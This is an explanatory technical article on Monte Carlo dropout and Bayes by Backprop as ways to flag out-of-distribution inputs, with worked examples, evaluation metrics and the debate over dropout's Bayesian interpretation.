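# Monte Carlo dropout and other Bayesian neural network approximations for detecting unfamiliar inputs

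## What it means for a network to notice an unfamiliar input

Monte Carlo dropout estimates how uncertain a neural network's output is. Like other Bayesian neural network approximations, it averages the outputs of many plausible versions of a trained network instead of using just one, and treats disagreement among them as a warning. One of the main uses of these techniques is to detect unfamiliar inputs. An unfamiliar input ("out-of-distribution" in most papers) comes from a different source than the training data. The usual example is a photograph of an object whose class was missing from training.

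A neural network classifier is a function with adjustable values called weights, often millions of them. Training sets the weights so that the outputs match the labels on a collection of examples. The trained network then assigns one of the classes from training to every input, even one that resembles none of the examples.

### A tree stump on the road

Automated cars often rely on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel of the camera image. Most such networks learn the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a public collection of labelled street scenes. To test networks on objects outside those classes, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, assembled 327 photographs of roads with something lying ahead, such as a sleigh or a tree stump. A network with 19 classes cannot label the stump "none of these", and it tends to be confident in the class it assigns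 instead. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) still lists loose cargo and fallen vegetation among the things that lead to overconfident and possibly dangerous predictions.

The reason is partly arithmetic. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

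pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Dividing by the sum makes the 19 outputs add up to one for any image, so the probabilities of road, car, person and the other classes must total one even at a pixel of the stump. The outputs also depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount to all 19 logits changes nothing, so an image that matches every class badly can get the same probabilities as one that matches every class well. The exponential also turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. If one logit is 3 above 18 equal others, its class gets a probability of 0.53. With a lead of 5 it gets 0.89, and with a lead of 8 it gets 0.99.

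In an early demonstration, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that had learned to read handwritten digits. It assigned the noise to some digit with an average probability of 91%. (A class for "anything else" sounds like the obvious fix, but it would need training examples of anything else, and nobody can collect a representative set of those.)

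### Averaging over the weights

Training data rarely determine a single setting of a network's weights, because many different settings fit the examples about equally well. These settings roughly agree on the training images, where the labels constrain them, but they can disagree about an unfamiliar input such as a tree stump. The Bayesian approach therefore keeps all the plausible settings and measures how far their answers diverge.

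Write w for the weights and D for the training data. The prior p(w) is a probability distribution over the weights before any data, often just a Gaussian around zero. The likelihood p(D | w) measures how well a given setting explains the training labels. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over the weights after the data have been taken into account:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

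For a new input x, the predictive distribution averages the network's output probabilities over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that ordinary training, which minimizes the usual loss plus a penalty on large weights, leads to a peak of the posterior if the prior is a zero-centred Gaussian. A deterministic baseline, meaning a single ordinary network scored by its own output probabilities, uses only that peak.

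Neither formula can be computed exactly for a real network. The denominator p(D) is itself an integral of p(D | w) p(w) over every possible setting of the weights, and Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, name the number of dimensions as the key obstacle. The weights pass through many layers of nonlinear functions, so the integral can't be solved algebraically. Brute force is even less practical because there are so many parameters. A ResNet-18 for small photographs, one of the networks in Sommer and Rügamer's comparison, has 11.2 million, and trying every combination of just two values per parameter would take a number of evaluations more than three million digits long.

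What remains is sampling. Nearly every method in this family follows the same procedure:

1. Obtain S settings of the weights, from the posterior or (almost always) from something that approximates it.
2. Run the input through the network once with each setting. Each run is a forward pass.
3. Average the S sets of output probabilities. This average, (1/S) Σₛ p(y | x, wₛ), stands in for the predictive distribution.
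4. Compute a score for how much the S outputs disagree.
5. Compare the score with a threshold. Below it, accept the averaged answer. Above it, hand over to a fallback, such as a human reviewer or a cautious driving mode.

The methods differ mainly in step 1, where a method may switch off random units, learn a distribution for every weight, fit a Gaussian around a trained network's weights, simulate a random walk through the posterior, or train several networks from scratch.

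The averaged probability has two sources of error, and running more passes reduces only one of them. The first is sampling noise. With independent draws, the standard error over S passes is at most 0.5/√S, which is 0.1 for 25 passes and 0.05 for 100, however many weights the network has. The second is the gap between the true posterior and the distribution sampled in step 1. If that distribution is a poor approximation, the average converges to the wrong value as the number of passes grows.

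### Splitting the uncertainty in two

A network can be unsure for two different reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data can in principle reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and it remains even if the right model is known. Smith and Gal illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, for which even the best possible model gives heads a 50% probability. Unfamiliar inputs ought to show up as epistemic uncertainty. In *probly*, which introduces a software package for comparing methods of estimating uncertainty, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) call an input from a never-seen distribution the prototypical case of ignorance.

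The standard way to separate the two uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equal. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions. Subtract the second from the first and the remainder is the mutual information, which serves as the epistemic part:

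mutual information = H(average of the pₛ) − average of the H(pₛ)

A classifier with two classes shows what the subtraction does.

| Output of the forward passes | Total (nats) | Aleatoric | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half (0.99, 0.01), half (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Half (0.7, 0.3), half (0.3, 0.7) | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| All (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

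If every pass returns (0.5, 0.5), all the weight settings give the two classes equal probability. If half the passes return (0.99, 0.01) and the other half return (0.01, 0.99), the two halves predict opposite classes with near certainty. The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, with a total entropy of 0.693, so the average alone can't distinguish them. The mutual information can, because it is 0 in the first case and 0.637 in the second.

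Mutual information can also be read as the amount one would expect to learn about the weights from being told the true label. If all plausible settings of the weights give the same probabilities, the label gives no evidence about which setting is right. Some researchers instead compute the variance of the output probabilities across passes. Smith and Gal showed that this variance is, up to a constant, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information, which would explain why this cruder score tends to work about as well.

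One criticism of the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is that mutual information can be low even when the passes disagree, if each prediction is itself vague. In the table, passes that return (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) favour opposite classes, yet their mutual information is only 0.082. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) review this objection in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* and credit it to Wimmer and colleagues. They also stress that the split is a modelling convention, because changing the class of models or the input features can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, or the reverse.

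The case where every pass returns (0.99, 0.01) is more worrying for a car. All the sampled settings then call the tree stump "road" with 99% probability, so both parts of the score are low and no formula will recover a warning from these outputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) treats this failure as built into the whole approach.

### Inputs that look similar to a detector

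Several other kinds of input cause trouble for classifiers, and a score meant for unfamiliar inputs may or may not react to them.

Ambiguous inputs come from the same source as the training data but have no single right answer. Smith and Gal give the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. It should produce high total entropy but little mutual information, so a detector based on total entropy will wrongly flag it as unfamiliar. Chan and colleagues found similar ambiguity in road scenes, where the distinction between cars, vans and rickshaws was too fuzzy for consistent labelling.

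A network can also misclassify familiar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting these errors as a separate task from detecting unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 80%. Flagging such a mistake is useful, but a benchmark for unfamiliar inputs counts it as a false alarm. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) reports that existing detectors also often confuse rare known objects with unknown ones in complex traffic scenes.

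A blurred photograph of a dog is a borderline case of an unfamiliar input. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts it as familiar because "dog" is still the correct label. In its standard tests, a detector should flag as unfamiliar only inputs from classes absent from training.

An attacker makes an adversarial input by slightly altering a familiar image until the network assigns it a wrong class with high probability. Smith and Gal hypothesized that such images lie far from the training data, in which case mutual information should detect them. But they also noted that the attack pushes the probability towards a single class, which lowers the entropy of the averaged prediction, and mutual information cannot exceed that entropy. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) later reported evidence against the hypothesis, finding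 that epistemic scores were worse than total and aleatoric scores at distinguishing adversarial images from the originals. A method that detects unfamiliar inputs well therefore cannot be assumed to detect adversarial ones.

### Measuring a detector

Any threshold trades missed detections against false alarms, and the right balance depends on the application. Researchers therefore usually compare scores by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

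Suppose three familiar inputs have scores of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30, and two unfamiliar ones have scores of 0.10 and 0.40. Of the six pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input, the unfamiliar input has the higher score in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so a network can be far too confident on noise and still detect it fairly well. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit reader gave its predictions on random noise an average probability of 91%, but the AUROC for separating noise from digits was 0.90 because real digits mostly received even higher probabilities. This makes the deterministic baseline harder to beat than its confidence on noise alone would suggest.

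AUROC also does not reflect how rare unfamiliar inputs are. In the obstacle photographs of Chan and colleagues, obstacles cover 0.12% of the pixels and clear road about 39%. A detector that catches 95% of obstacle pixels and raises a false alarm on 5% of road pixels would flag about 17 pixels of empty road for every obstacle pixel it catches.

An AUROC also depends on which unfamiliar inputs were used to compute it. Near out-of-distribution inputs closely resemble the training data, while far ones plainly do not. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use photographs of other everyday objects as the near group, and their far group includes handwritten digits, house numbers and surface textures. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defined near sets as differing from the training data only in their classes, and far sets as also differing visibly in style.

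That rule doesn't work for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection whose usual version has 1,000 classes. With so many classes, hardly anything is clearly remote in meaning, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. They labeled the harder sets "near", so lower scores on those sets aren't evidence that inputs resembling the training data are harder to detect. That pattern does appear elsewhere. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label parts of speech in newspaper text, and its output probabilities separated that text from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80. The AUROC was only 0.61 for weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire.

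### The 2021 survey's case for Monte Carlo dropout

*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of practical safety methods for neural networks, describes Monte Carlo dropout and competing Bayesian approximations as sharing the goal of a "self-assessment" mechanism that detects unknown input concepts and thereby possible weaknesses of the model. According to the survey, Monte Carlo dropout stood out because it combined a Bayesian motivation, conceptual simplicity, and the ability to scale to networks of the size that applications need.

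That sentence compares Monte Carlo dropout only with other Bayesian approximations, such as learned weight distributions. A page later, Houben and colleagues list the method's shortcomings, including a risk of overconfident wrong predictions, and describe deep ensembles (several networks trained separately from different random starts) as equally simple and scalable, with more diverse uncertainty estimates. So even in 2021, only its Bayesian motivation, not its simplicity or scalability, set Monte Carlo dropout apart from its most obvious rival.

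## Monte Carlo dropout and the dispute over its Bayesian reading

Monte Carlo dropout gets its many weight settings from dropout, a training technique that was already common as a way to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits accidents of its training examples that don't recur in new data. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012. At every training step, it sets each unit (one of the numbers that a layer passes to the next) to zero with some probability p. The dropout mask is the random pattern of units set to zero in one forward pass. Since any unit may be missing, the network can't learn to depend on a few units working together.

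Most software also multiplies the surviving outputs by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average unchanged. With p = 0.5, a unit with output 3 passes on 0 half the time and 6 the other half. Ordinary dropout stops after training, so every unit contributes to every prediction and the network is deterministic again.

### Keeping the masks on

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on at prediction time and treating each pass as a sample from an approximate posterior. The method is short:

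1. Train a network with dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), as usual.
2. At prediction time, leave the dropout layers active. Put any other layer that behaves differently in training, such as batch normalization, into its prediction mode.
3. Run the input through the network T times, with a new random mask each time.
4. Average the T outputs and score their disagreement, for instance by mutual information.

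Monte Carlo dropout doesn't change training, so it also works on networks already trained with dropout. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 forward passes to draw smooth plots, but 10 gave a reasonable estimate.

Why would the masks disagree more about an unfamiliar input? Postels, Ferroni and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation*, give the usual intuition. Training under dropout penalizes the errors that missing units cause, so the network learns to compensate for them, but only on inputs like its training examples. Nothing in training makes the masked networks agree about a tree stump. (Nothing makes them disagree about it either.)

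Gal and Ghahramani demonstrated the effect on a network that reads handwritten digits. They rotated an image of a 1 in twelve steps and ran 100 passes at each step. The network labelled the first five images as 1s, the next two as 5s and the rest as 7s. For the two images labelled as 5s, the logits varied so much across passes that the ranges for competing classes overlapped.

### From dropout to a posterior

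The argument that these passes are samples from something like a posterior goes through variational inference, which picks from a simple family of distributions q(w) the one closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p), the average of log(q/p) under q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Minimizing the divergence from the posterior amounts to minimizing

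−∫ q(w) log p(D | w) dw + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

because the intractable p(D) only adds a constant. The first term favours weights that explain the training labels, and the second keeps q close to the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani's family has one matrix of ordinary weights, M, for each layer. A sample of that layer's weights is

W = M · diag(z), where each zⱼ is 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise

If zⱼ is 0, column j of M becomes zero, which has the same effect as switching off the unit that feeds it. M can absorb the software's factor of 1/(1 − p). (Gal and Ghahramani themselves use the letter p for the probability of keeping a unit.)

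The first term of the objective is an average over all possible dropout masks. Sampling one random mask per training example gives an estimate that is noisy but correct on average. For a classifier, that estimate is the ordinary training loss under dropout.

The KL term takes more work. In the appendix with the full derivation, Gal and Ghahramani give each sampled column a little Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The column then comes from a narrow Gaussian around its trained value with probability 1 − p, and from an equally narrow one around zero with probability p. If the prior is a Gaussian around zero with standard deviation 1/l, and the network has many hidden units, the divergence is approximately

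(1 − p) · l²/2 · ‖M‖² + terms that do not depend on M

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared weights. That is weight decay. After division by the number of training examples N, the objective for a classifier equals the usual dropout loss with weight decay coefficient λ, provided that

λ = (1 − p) l² / 2N

On this account, anyone who has trained a classifier with dropout and weight decay has already performed variational inference without meaning to.

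The match holds only if, among other conditions, dropout precedes every layer of weights, because a layer without it has fixed weights and contributes no uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani's own digit-recognition network used dropout only before its last layer, a placement they describe as usual in image networks.

The Bayesian reading also requires weight decay to correspond to a defensible prior. With 50,000 examples, p = 0.5 and λ = 0.0001, the formula implies a prior standard deviation of 0.22 for each entry of M. Doubling the dataset at the same λ lowers it to 0.16, although a prior shouldn't depend on the size of the dataset. In practice, people choose the dropout rate and weight decay by other means. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) reports a dropout rate of 12.5% and a decay of 0.01, chosen by grid search to maximize accuracy.

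Gal and Ghahramani stated their result in terms of a deep Gaussian process, a model that puts a probability distribution directly on functions. As a result, the spread of the predictions depends on the network's activation function. They trained networks on a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide and used them to predict values beyond its end. The spread widened away from the data with ReLU units, whose output can grow without limit, but stayed bounded with tanh units, which level off. Neither version predicted the seasonal cycle correctly, but the widening spread marked the ReLU predictions as unreliable. With dropout turned off for prediction, the ReLU network produced an equally senseless value with no indication that it was unreliable.

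In early tests on ten regression datasets, Monte Carlo dropout gave the held-out data a higher likelihood than two specialized Bayesian methods did. On the Boston house prices dataset, setting the dropout probability p to zero reduced the log-likelihood from −2.46 to −2.59, about the same as the better of the two specialized methods, at −2.57. The dispute is mostly about whether the spread in predictions that produces such gains is related to a posterior.

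### A spread that ignores the amount of data

Ian Osband objected in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, that the spread of Monte Carlo dropout need not shrink as data accumulate, whereas a posterior normally narrows as examples rule out more weight settings.

A network with a single weight w shows the problem. With m equal to 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise, its output is

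m · w · x / (1 − p)

The average of this output is wx and its variance is w²x² p/(1 − p), which does not depend on the number of training examples, N. With p = 0.5, w = 2 and x = 1, the output is either 0 or 4 and the standard deviation is 2, whether w was fitted to ten examples or ten million. An exact posterior for the slope of a line, by contrast, narrows as examples are added. With noise of standard deviation 1 and every example at x = 1, its standard deviation is about 0.1 after 100 examples and 0.01 after 10,000.

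This calculation takes w as given, but w is itself the product of training under dropout. Averaged over the masks, the squared error on an example (xᵢ, yᵢ) is

(yᵢ − w xᵢ)² + w² xᵢ² p/(1 − p)

The second part is the variance of the output, so training does favor a smaller spread. The w that minimizes the total over all examples is (1 − p) times the ordinary least-squares slope. As N grows, the least-squares slope approaches the true slope β, so w approaches (1 − p)β and the variance approaches p(1 − p)β²x². For β = 2, p = 0.5 and x = 1, the output is either 0 or 2, with a standard deviation of 1. Training has halved the spread, but the average prediction is now 1 instead of the correct 2, and more data will change neither the spread nor the average.

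Real networks do better than this because they can divide the slope among many units. If 100 units with separate masks each carry an equal share, the average prediction rises to 1.98 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.2. The limit still depends on the number of units and on p, not on the number of examples. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016) derives a similar variational reading of dropout and warns that its uncertainty is "effectively fixed in advance" by the dropout probability.

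Gal and Ghahramani had already seen a symptom of this problem. They trained a simulated agent that chose each action from a single random dropout pass, so that its uncertainty would drive it to explore. It reached a given reward after 25 batches of training, while an agent with a standard exploration rule took 175. The dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches, which they attributed to the random moves it was still making. Those moves would have ended if the spread of its predictions across dropout passes had narrowed with experience.

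The objection matters less for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because a spread that is too wide by the same factor everywhere leaves the ranking of inputs, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. But the size of the spread no longer measures how much remains to be learned.

### Learning the dropout probability

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) responded in *Concrete Dropout* by letting the network learn the dropout rate p from the data, and they thanked Osband for discussions that led to the work. They pointed out that when p is fixed, a network can lower its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which must also fit the labels.

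Their objective restores a part of the KL term that ordinary dropout can ignore because it is constant when p is fixed. For a layer with K input units, the term becomes

(1 − p) · l²/2 · ‖M‖² − K · H(p), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

H(p) is largest at p = 0.5, so this part pulls p towards 0.5. The loss divides the whole term by N, which weakens the pull as examples accumulate. Fitting the labels favours a smaller p, since masks make the network fit them less well. With enough data, p and the spread should therefore both fall towards zero.

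Learning p by gradient descent requires a derivative, and a mask that is either 0 or 1 has none. Gal and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation that takes values between 0 and 1:

z̃ = sigmoid( (1/t) · [log p − log(1 − p) + log u − log(1 − u)] )

Here sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)), u is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and t is a temperature, set to 0.1 in their code. The layer multiplies the unit's output by 1 − z̃. With p = 0.2, a draw of u = 0.9 gives z̃ = 0.9997, which practically switches the unit off. A draw of u = 0.5 gives a z̃ of about one in a million, which leaves the unit on. The value of z̃ is almost always close to 0 or 1, yet it changes smoothly with p. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), which introduced this kind of smoothing, notes that the gradients are biased for the original on/off problem but have low variance.

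In a test on noisy points along a straight line, the learned dropout probabilities fell from about 0.5 in every layer with 10 examples to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic spread also shrank. On CamVid, a set of labelled road scenes, learned probabilities gave a segmentation score of 67.4, against 67.2 for a hand-tuned p of 0.2. The larger benefit was avoiding a grid search over p, which requires training a big network many times.

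Concrete Dropout therefore makes the spread depend on the amount of data, but the one-weight network suggests that the spread may not shrink at the right rate. With β = 2, a standard Gaussian prior, and ten examples at x = 1 with noise of standard deviation 1, the objective drives p below one in ten million. This leaves a spread of about 0.0002, whereas the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.3. When there is only one weight, dropout can only set it to zero or a single trained value, so once the data rule out zero, learning p removes nearly all the spread instead of narrowing it gradually.

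### A divergence with no value

Zoubin Ghahramani, a co-author of the original paper, also co-wrote a critique of its mathematics. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) showed that the objective contains an undefined divergence, KL(q ‖ p). Each weight column in a dropout layer is either zero or its trained value, so the approximate posterior q puts all its probability on a finite set of points. The Gaussian prior p gives every single point zero probability. The divergence is defined only if q gives zero probability to everything that p does, but q gives these points positive probability.

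Replacing the points with narrow Gaussians avoids the problem only while their width is above zero. For a single weight with trained value m, p = 0.5 and a standard Gaussian prior, the divergence is about 3.4 + m²/4 when σ = 0.01 and m is much larger than σ. With σ = 10⁻³³, which Gal and Ghahramani suggest as an example of a computer's rounding limit, it is about 74.8 + m²/4. The constant goes to infinity as σ goes to zero, but the m²/4 term does not change, so the gradients, and therefore the trained network, stay the same.

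Gal's doctoral thesis had offered a second repair, which restricts both q and the prior to a fine grid of values. Hron and colleagues proved that both repairs lead to the same limit once one subtracts a constant that grows without bound, and they named this limit the quasi-KL divergence. It has the same gradients as the objective in the original paper, so existing networks don't need to be retrained.

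The quasi-KL divergence weakens the Bayesian interpretation because it can be negative, and minimizing it no longer maximizes a lower bound on the probability of the data. Variational methods often use that bound to choose the settings of the prior, and Hron and colleagues suggest that losing it may be why users of dropout have to find those settings by trial on validation data. They left open whether minimizing the quasi-KL yields a sensible approximation of the posterior. In one encouraging example, they approximated a Gaussian by a distribution confined to a line, and the best line ran along the direction in which the Gaussian was widest.

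*Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) gave a Bayesian reading of dropout with Gaussian noise in place of on/off masks, using a prior proportional to 1/|w|. Hron and colleagues also criticized this reading, proving that for standard networks the prior generally leaves no valid posterior to approximate. They recast the method as maximum likelihood with a penalty.

### Point masses in fixed places

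Monte Carlo dropout's family of approximating distributions may be poor even if its objective is valid. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) examined where this family can place probability and concluded that the method is "essentially non-Bayesian".

In their clearest test, they generated noisy data from a weighted sum of ten bump-shaped functions, for which the exact posterior over the ten weights is known to be a single Gaussian. Dropout on ten weights allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and none matched the true weights, so the approximation gave the true model zero probability. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout approximation was infinite, compared with 3.19 for a mean-field Gaussian, which treats the weights as independent.

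An infinite divergence doesn't by itself imply bad predictions, since any finite set of weight settings, including a deep ensemble, has one.

The complaint about location is harder to dismiss. If two weights are trained to the values (a, b), dropout can only set them to (a, b), (a, 0), (0, b) or (0, 0). Suppose the true posterior has two peaks, at (3, 1) and (1, 3). Only (a, b) can have two nonzero weights, so dropout can reach at most one peak and must put its remaining probability on settings outside both peaks. Gal and Ghahramani had described their approximate posterior as highly multimodal, but Le Folgoc and colleagues argue that the extra peaks are an artefact of the design, because they appear even when the true posterior has only one.

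Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest that dropout performs crude inference in a different model, whose prior favours weights of exactly zero. Each weight has an on/off variable, which dropout draws from its prior and never updates with data. They mask individual weights, whereas standard dropout masks whole units, but the two are the same in their ten-weight test. *Bayesian Dropout* (2015) instead interprets dropout as optimal inference under a particular constraint.

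### An ensemble with shared weights

One can also defend the method without claiming that it approximates a posterior. Each mask selects part of the full network as a smaller network, and dropout on a layer of 1,000 units can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Monte Carlo dropout averages the predictions of a random sample of these networks and measures how much they disagree. Gal and Ghahramani acknowledge that earlier work had presented the averaging step as model averaging. On this view, it doesn't matter if the divergence is undefined, and only experiments can show whether the disagreement identifies unfamiliar inputs.

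The members of a Monte Carlo dropout ensemble are similar because they share one set of weights and training pushes them all towards the same answers at the same time. Gillis and Trappenberg credit the strongest uncertainty estimates to methods that combine several solutions found separately, and they do not count Monte Carlo dropout among these. They describe Masksembles, a 2021 method that uses a fixed set of masks, as an interpolation between Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble.

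If Monte Carlo dropout is really an ensemble, it is a direct alternative to deep ensembles, but its members vary less. Its remaining advantage is that it needs only one trained network.

### Computing the spread without sampling

A separate line of work accepts the dropout distribution and tries to avoid the repeated passes. Postels and colleagues replaced sampling with error propagation, the technique physicists use to work out how measurement errors affect a result. A single pass carries a mean and a variance for every unit:

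1. At the first dropout layer, a unit with output a acquires a variance of p(1 − p)a², if the software doesn't rescale the survivors.
2. A layer with weights W turns the covariance matrix Σ of its inputs into WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. At a nonlinear function, the method substitutes the tangent line and uses JΣJᵀ, where J holds the slopes.
4. At a later dropout layer, a unit that already has variance v ends up with p(1 − p)a² + (1 − p)²v + p(1 − p)v.

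The covariance matrix Σ has one entry for every pair of units, which is far too many for an image network. Postels and colleagues therefore kept only the variances, treating the units as independent. They also assumed that the inputs to ReLU units follow a Gaussian, and they ignored the effect of correlations on the means.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If two units both copy an earlier unit with variance v, their sum has variance 4v and their difference has variance zero, but the method assigns 2v to both.

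How much this matters depends on where the dropout layers are. If the only dropout layer comes just before a linear output layer, the calculation is exact. Postels and colleagues also tested a road-scene segmentation network with dropout in its middle layers. There the method badly underestimated the variance, with an average discrepancy of 93.7% of the variance that sampling gave. The two methods still produced similar maps of uncertain regions, and the error rate rose with uncertainty in much the same way for both, so they ranked the pixels in largely the same order.

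To test unfamiliar inputs, they left pedestrians and cyclists out of training, this time using a single dropout layer before the final classifier. Average uncertainty rose most for these two classes, compared with a network trained on all classes. The rise is encouraging, but an average doesn't show how well a threshold would separate those pixels from the rest.

*Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to transformers and other modern networks. The method handles normalization layers, lets the variance affect the means, and fits a few scaling factors on held-out data to correct errors that build up with depth. It still assumes independent units, because tracking the correlations in a transformer would take a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much memory. One prediction takes two to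 three times as much computation as an ordinary pass. On ImageNet, the method's uncertainty estimates ranked the network's likely mistakes better than an average of four sampled passes did. These experiments used learned Gaussian distributions over the weights instead of dropout masks.

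## Learning a distribution for every weight

Dropout can only set a weight to zero or to one trained value. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) instead gives every weight its own Gaussian, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that training adjusts separately. The method, Bayes by Backprop, is a form of variational inference, as is dropout under its Bayesian interpretation. But Bayes by Backprop makes the distribution over the weights explicit, and each standard deviation can shrink with more training data.

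The Gaussians are independent, which makes this a mean-field approximation. It needs two numbers per weight. A Gaussian that included the correlations between weights would need about half a trillion numbers for a single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units.

### One training step

Bayes by Backprop minimizes the usual variational objective, the data term plus the divergence from the prior, and estimates its gradient from a random draw of the weights:

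1. For each weight, draw ε from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Set w = μ + σε.
3. Use ordinary backpropagation to compute g, the gradient of −log p(D | w) − log p(w) at the sampled weights.
4. Move μ against g, and move σ against gε − 1/σ.

Step 2 puts all the randomness into ε. Once ε is fixed, w changes smoothly with μ and σ, so both have a gradient. The term −1/σ comes from the divergence and tends to increase σ. To keep σ positive, Blundell and colleagues adjust ρ instead and set σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)), which multiplies the gradient for σ by 1/(1 + exp(−ρ)).

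Take the one-weight network again, with output wx, a standard Gaussian prior, and ten examples at x = 1 whose labels average 2 with noise of standard deviation 1. The gradient is then g = 10(w − 2) + w. Start from μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.01, and compare two possible draws:

| | ε = 1 | ε = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled weight w | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient for μ | −9 | −20 |
| Gradient for σ | −11 | 18 |
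| New μ | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| New σ | 0.517 | 0.473 |

Both draws move μ towards 2, but they move σ in opposite directions. The average gradient for σ is 3.5, so σ shrinks in the long run. With small enough steps, training settles near μ = 1.82 and σ = 0.30, which is the exact posterior.

At prediction time, each forward pass samples new weights from the trained Gaussians. When Blundell and colleagues fitted a noisy curve this way, the predictions spread out where there were no training points, while an ordinary network confidently predicted a single continuation of the curve.

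### Sensitivity to the prior and to the starting point

Bayes by Backprop's accuracy on handwritten digits depended on the choice of prior. With a plain Gaussian prior, the error rate was 1.82% for a network with 400 units per layer and 2.04% with 1,200 units, worse than the 1.88% of an unregularized network of that size. Blundell and colleagues also used a prior that mixed a broad Gaussian with a very narrow one, so that most weights could stay close to zero while a few grew large. This reduced the error at 1,200 units to 1.32%, about the same as dropout's 1.36%.

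The widths of the prior's two Gaussians were chosen on validation data. Learning them during training made the results worse. The prior has only a few parameters, so it adapted faster than the weights, fit their poor initial values, and then held the network near them.

The starting value of σ matters too. If σ is large, the sampled networks produce mostly noise and g carries little information. If σ is tiny, the −1/σ term raises ρ by about one learning rate per step. At a rate of 0.001, σ then takes roughly 1,000 steps to grow by a factor of 2.7.

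### Reducing the noise in the gradients

In a real network, the gradient for each weight contains noise from the random draws of all the others. Averaging over a minibatch, the group of examples in one training step, should reduce it. But a separate set of weights for every example would be very slow, so the simple implementation draws one set for the whole minibatch and every example inherits the same random error. The variance of the averaged gradient is

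V/M + C(M − 1)/M

where M is the number of examples, V is the variance for one example and C is the covariance between two. Only the first term shrinks with M. If V = 1 and C = 0.01, going from 100 examples to 10,000 merely halves the variance, from 0.020 to 0.010.

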